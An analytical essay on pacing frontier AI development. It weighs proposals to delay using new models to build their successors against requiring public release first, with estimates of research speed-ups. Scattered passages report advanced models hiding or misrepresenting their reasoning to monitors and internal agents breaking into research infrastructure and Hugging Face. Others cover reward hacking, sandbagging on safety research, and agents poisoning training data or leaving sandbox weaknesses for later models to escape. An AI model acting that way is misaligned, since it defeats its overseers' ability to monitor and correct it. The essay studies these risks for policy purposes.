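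Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But Anthropic did lose sales by withholding Mythos Preview for months, so commercial incentives alone don't determine what a developer will do.

### How much time the developer would save

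The earlier formula for the feedback loop can also give the speed of a whole research programme. Consider the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long it takes to get from one model to the next. Let *u* be the share of it that the developer spends waiting for users' feedback, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The programme then runs faster than before by a factor of

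1 / [*u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*].

Without the feedback step, the factor is *s*/(1 − *u*).

In the earlier example, users accounted for half of the loop. A developer that mainly wants research skill would depend on them less, so suppose user feedback takes up 10 days of a 100-day critical path. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other 90 days shrink to nine and the path takes 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast as before. If the developer also drops the feedback step, the path takes nine days, about 11 times as fast as before.

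| Speed-up of everything else | Total speed-up with user feedback | Total speed-up without it | Advantage of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 11.1 | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 111 | 12 times as fast |

As long as the developer waits for user feedback, it can never work more than ten times as fast as it did at first. It therefore has little temptation to skip that feedback while AI helps only modestly, but the temptation becomes very strong once AI does nearly everything.

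These figures exaggerate the time saved, partly because the developer would still need some feedback from its staff and agents. If getting that feedback took one day, the path would take ten days instead of nine, and the speed-up would be tenfold.

AI will also speed up some steps much less than others. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that AI able to do all of a researcher's mental work might make software progress (better algorithms, data and tools, without extra computing power) ten times faster. He considered the time that large experiments take to be the strongest objection, and he also mentioned new training runs and the need for people to approve decisions. On the most sceptical view he described, research could never go more than two or three times as fast, however much mental work AI supplied.

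Davidson thought a developer might find ways around each obstacle, such as stopping experiments once the answer was clear or accepting a shorter training run. If better algorithms made training 10,000 times more efficient, the developer could train for one month instead of three and still have more than 3,000 times as much effective computing power. But these are only possibilities, and some waiting would remain. Suppose 40 of the 90 days are spent on experiments and training that become only twice as fast, while the other 50 days of work become ten times as fast. The path then takes 35 days with users' feedback and 25 days without it. Dropping the feedback step makes the programme 40% faster, compared with 111% in the simpler example.

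Developers usually continue their research while users try a model. Assuming that they stop is the biggest source of exaggeration in estimates of the time saved by skipping public feedback. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 to the public in September. If all ten days of feedback overlap with the nine days of other work, the developer can have a new model every ten days instead of every 19. Dropping the feedback step would then save one day in ten.

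With that overlap, the feedback arrives too late for the next model and can only help the one after it. Measured in models, the lag grows as research speeds up. If everything else becomes 100 times faster, a developer that doesn't wait for users can produce a new model in less than a day, so user feedback on each model arrives about 11 models later. Release would no longer delay the research, but much of the feedback would be about faults the developer had already fixed or habits that newer models no longer had. The developer might reasonably ask whether that feedback justified the staff and chips needed for release.

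### How much AI speeds up research now

The best available measurement comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

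The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

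The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The starting point may also inflate the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

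METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's recent ones. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

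These unreleased models support the idea that a developer can make progress without the public. Anthropic finished the latest of them in September or October, and their scores rose quickly although no customer had used them. But Anthropic was also getting feedback on its public models in those months, and it may have used what it learned. The index also favours tasks that a computer program or another model can grade, and a developer needs users least for those tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The index therefore can't show whether the unreleased models are better at the things that only users would notice.

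Staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

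Both numbers could be true under the formula. If AI makes part of the work 12 times faster and the rest, which took about 45% of the original time, is unchanged, the work as a whole goes twice as fast. The unchanged part could include training runs, large experiments and decisions that wait for a manager, as well as feedback from users. It is also quite possible that staff overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's earlier trial did.

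OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday doesn't mean that research was moving 3.1 times as fast, as Liberty points out. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but an extra experiment may teach the company little.

Anthropic's redactions make METR's reasoning hard to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by exactly how much. He defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the company has another reason not to release its best models, since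 rivals could use them to speed up their own work.

AI has achieved this acceleration mainly by assisting Anthropic's researchers, and it can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

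At the present pace, Anthropic would save only a little time by giving up users' feedback. If a generation of models that used to take 100 days now takes 50, including ten spent waiting for users, dropping that step would make the company 25% faster, or less if the feedback overlaps with other work. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If AI cut the other 40 days of work to ten, a company that still waited ten days for its users would spend half its time waiting.

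## Should a model be released to the public before it helps build its successor?

A developer has a strong reason to stop waiting for users if doing so could double its speed. In late 2026, two proposals to slow such a developer by law appeared within days of each other. By then, some people who build the models had begun to doubt that the public should ever get them.

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, for her report of 24 November, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and even whether to train new ones. One worry was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.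 The sources are anonymous, but neither company disputed their account in the replies Mills quotes. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Six days later, Amodei proposed a legal requirement that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with exemptions for work on alignment, security and safety.

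On 2 December, Patel endorsed an amended version of the idea, under which no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days.

### Patel's argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Building a successor is the most dangerous thing a developer can do with a model, because the successor will have all of the model's dangerous abilities and new ones besides.
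2. The problems a developer must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build a successor.
3. A model that is too dangerous for the public is therefore too dangerous to build its successor.
4. Public use would help developers improve alignment, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, and make it harder for one company to gain extreme power.
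5. Developers will not release their best models voluntarily, because the commercial incentive to keep them internal is growing.
6. The law should therefore require public use first, and it should bind the whole industry.

AdamYedidia (2026) argues in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that a developer should take the lower-stakes risk of releasing a model to the public before the higher-stakes risk of letting it help build its successor. Patel compares a developer that withholds a model from the public but lets it build the next one to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

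Patel's rule would give a developer time after training to add safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could differ from the internal one. In his example, Anthropic could use Claude Mythos for AI research only if Claude Fable, the more restricted configuration of the same model, had been in public use. Because Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic would have had to wait until September to use Mythos 5 this way.

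### Does safety for research include safety for the public?

The most important claim is that any model safe to use for research is also safe enough to release. If it is true, the rule would never hold back a model that was safe to use for research.

The claim is convincing for dangers that come from the model itself. A model that deceives customers about its work may also deceive researchers, and the researchers have more to lose. Patel also applies the claim to monitoring, arguing that if a developer's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of rogue agents inside the data centre.

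An internal model can be much easier to trick than a public one without much risk that anyone will exploit the weakness. Suppose one person in 100,000 would try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would include about 9,000 such people, while a staff of 5,000 would probably include none. The developer also knows who its employees are and can dismiss them. A public model has to withstand thousands of strangers, each of whom can keep rewording a request until something works.

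Hostile input still matters inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could cause harm with an internal system, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Agents also read web pages and code written by strangers, which may contain malicious instructions. But these problems call for less protection than a public service needs, and some of it is of a different kind. For example, a developer could have a poor filter for questions about pathogens but a good reviewer that looks for sabotage in training code.

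The subset claim is therefore too strong, but a weaker one holds. If a developer is withholding a model because it can't control it, it shouldn't let that model build its successor. According to Mills, lack of control is one reason staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried, so Patel's argument applies to their models, though not to every model that strangers might misuse.

Keeping a model internal doesn't fully protect people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible.

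### How a fault could pass to a successor

The model in the earlier example sometimes garbles the dose of a medicine in Burmese. If nobody on the staff writes to it in Burmese, the fault could reach the next model in at least three ways.

The first is training data. Developers can have a model write practice conversations for its successor, and some of the Burmese ones would contain the wrong dose. The successor would learn this error along with everything else, because distillation passes on a model's faults as well as its abilities.

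A model can also pass on a fault when it grades its successor's answers. It may accept the wrong dose because it would have given the same one. Reinforcement learning would then reward the new model for the mistake, even if the practice conversations had been perfect.

The third way an old model's mistakes can affect its successor is through the code it writes. Suppose the old model writes a program to remove damaged text from the training data, and the program wrongly removes some undamaged Burmese text. The successor would have less Burmese to learn from and might make new mistakes. Developers reuse code that seems to work, so the program could keep removing Burmese text for several generations of models.

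Patel fears that agents might deliberately poison the training data or leave hidden weaknesses in the sandboxes so that later models can escape.

Several cases provide evidence for parts of these routes. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because its reward ignored them, which shows that training can teach a model behavior that its grader overlooks. GPT-4o became more sycophantic when OpenAI rewarded it for answers users liked. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which showed that they could interfere with systems it used for training. But nobody in these cases traced a fault from one generation of models to the next, so the cases don't show how often a fault would survive the whole process.

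Some faults would fade as each model helps build the next. For example, if each model makes a certain error 80% as often as its predecessor, the rate falls to about a third of the original after five generations. But if the grader scores the error slightly too highly, so that each model makes it 20% more often than the last, the rate rises to about two and a half times the original over the same period. A developer that finds the fault in the first model can correct the data, the grader and the code before they affect later models.

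### What 90 days of public use would catch

Public use would give the developer a chance to find the Burmese fault. At the earlier rate of 100 mistakes a day on a large public service, the fault would occur about 9,000 times in 90 days. If users reported one in 1,000, the developer would get about nine reports in that time, or one or two in 14 days. If only staff used the model, the developer would get none, however long it waited.

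Nine reports are easy to miss, and 90 days is too short for the slowest harms to show. Even so, Patel's amendment would guarantee a public release. Amodei's version would allow a developer to release the model during the waiting period but would not require it.

Public use is a much poorer test of how a model behaves when it does AI research. The public has no access to a developer's training code, so a model that tampers with that code but behaves well elsewhere could have a billion conversations a day without giving users a reason to complain. In *AI #194*, thezvi mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Most people who ask it for recipes or tax help would have no way to notice this.

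AdamYedidia, who found most of Patel's essay persuasive, doubts that a trouble-free public period would provide much evidence that a model can safely build its successor. An example shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would sabotage research. Suppose also that a sound model gets through 90 days of public use without serious trouble 99% of the time, and that a saboteur does so 95% of the time because it has little reason to misbehave with ordinary users. After a trouble-free period, the chance that the model is a saboteur is

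(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

The developer has learned almost nothing. If saboteurs got through only half the time, the chance would fall to about 5%, which is more useful but not very reassuring.

Some public use resembles a developer's own. Programmers who give an agent long tasks in their own code might catch it cheating on tests or evading restrictions, and a model that does either would be a bad choice for AI research. But Patel also suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. Public use would then exclude the tasks most like building a successor.

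The developer would have to test those tasks separately. Under Amodei's exemption for safety work, staff could spend the waiting period giving the model realistic research in a sealed copy of the company's systems and looking for sabotage. Requiring both these tests and public use would uncover more faults than requiring either alone.

### Misuse and copying

The most obvious objection to Patel's amendment is that a public model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Patel answers that the developer should delay the release until its safeguards work, and should not use the model to build a successor until then. If no safeguard could make a model fit for public release, the developer would never be able to release it or use it to build a successor.

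Patel's rule would tempt a company in a race to declare its safeguards ready too soon, because the wait starts at release and every extra week spent on safeguards delays the successor by up to a week. Under Amodei's rule, the wait starts when training ends, so further safety testing during that period doesn't delay the developer's research. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous release, which would reduce the risk of companies releasing models too soon but would require officials to judge when a company's safeguards were good enough.

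Some of Mills's sources favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. This would be safer than general release but, like staged access, would produce narrower feedback.

Without further precautions, a competitor could also use a newly released model for its own AI research for 90 days while the company that trained it could not. To prevent this, Patel proposes that public versions refuse such work, but determined users will try to get around the refusals. Developers would also find it hard to block AI research without blocking much ordinary programming.

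Rivals can gain from a released model even if it never helps them with research, for example by training their own models on its outputs (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because Chinese developers also learn from published research, leaked ideas and espionage. ChinaTalk argues that holding American models back for longer would deprive Chinese developers of new models to learn from. Patel's rule would give them more to learn from if it led an American company to release a model it would otherwise have kept to itself.

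But Patel wants to limit how far one company can pull ahead, and giving competitors access helps with that. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes how a developer with a narrow lead might keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that rivals couldn't match. Altman rejected this approach in a July 2026 interview, saying that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". A public release can't easily help American competitors keep up without also helping Chinese ones.

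### How much a wait would slow development

Waiting also delays AI progress, though critics of Amodei's proposal mostly complain that the delay would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much a waiting period would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, do the same for superintelligence.

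| Length of wait | Automated AI research (Lifland) | Automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for. He stresses that his estimates are medians of very wide distributions. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because it adds up over several generations. It stays modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

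Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day wait more harshly. He likens Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before a critical level of capability. The waits would then add only 84 days in total, even if research stopped completely during each one.

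Patel's version would slow development more, because the developer would have to prepare the release before the 90 days began. If preparation took 42 days, as it did for Mythos Preview's release to partners, the model could not help build a successor until 132 days after it was ready for staff. Lifland, who wants a longer wait than Amodei does, would presumably see the extra delay as an advantage. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so a wait of a few months would not be enough.

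Waiting to build a model can have benefits beyond delaying dangerous capabilities. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Lifland's modelling suggests this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But according to the Reuters report in Global News, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the wait and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

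Any waiting period also needs a way to check that developers observe it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps to its 14 days, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. Even an honest company can find that hard to decide, since a better method for finding a model's mistakes may also make the next model more capable. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, to verify that companies' safety practices work as described. In his response to Amodei's essay, thezvi says that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that was promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

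Patel's rule would be easier to check in one respect, because model releases are public. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a company had used the model for research before releasing it.

People might disagree about what counts as a new model. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems can change continuously, without the separate versions that customers get. A developer could make a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant enough to start a new waiting period. Lifland's estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days assume that it applies to every improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

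### What the law requires of internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use explicitly. As Kwon and Casper described them in January 2026, both require developers to provide quarterly summaries of internal use and review their safety frameworks every year. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law defines terms such as "extensively", which help determine when the duties apply, or gives regulators an independent way to verify what companies tell them. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

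EU law is less clear on internal deployment. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question. The accompanying code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models must reassess them when their capabilities change materially, but can decide for themselves what counts as material.

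None of the duties that Kwon and Casper list requires a developer to gather feedback from outside users before it uses a model to build another. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, could even discourage release, because regulators could enforce it only against systems that a company has released. A developer could avoid enforcement by keeping its most capable model internal.
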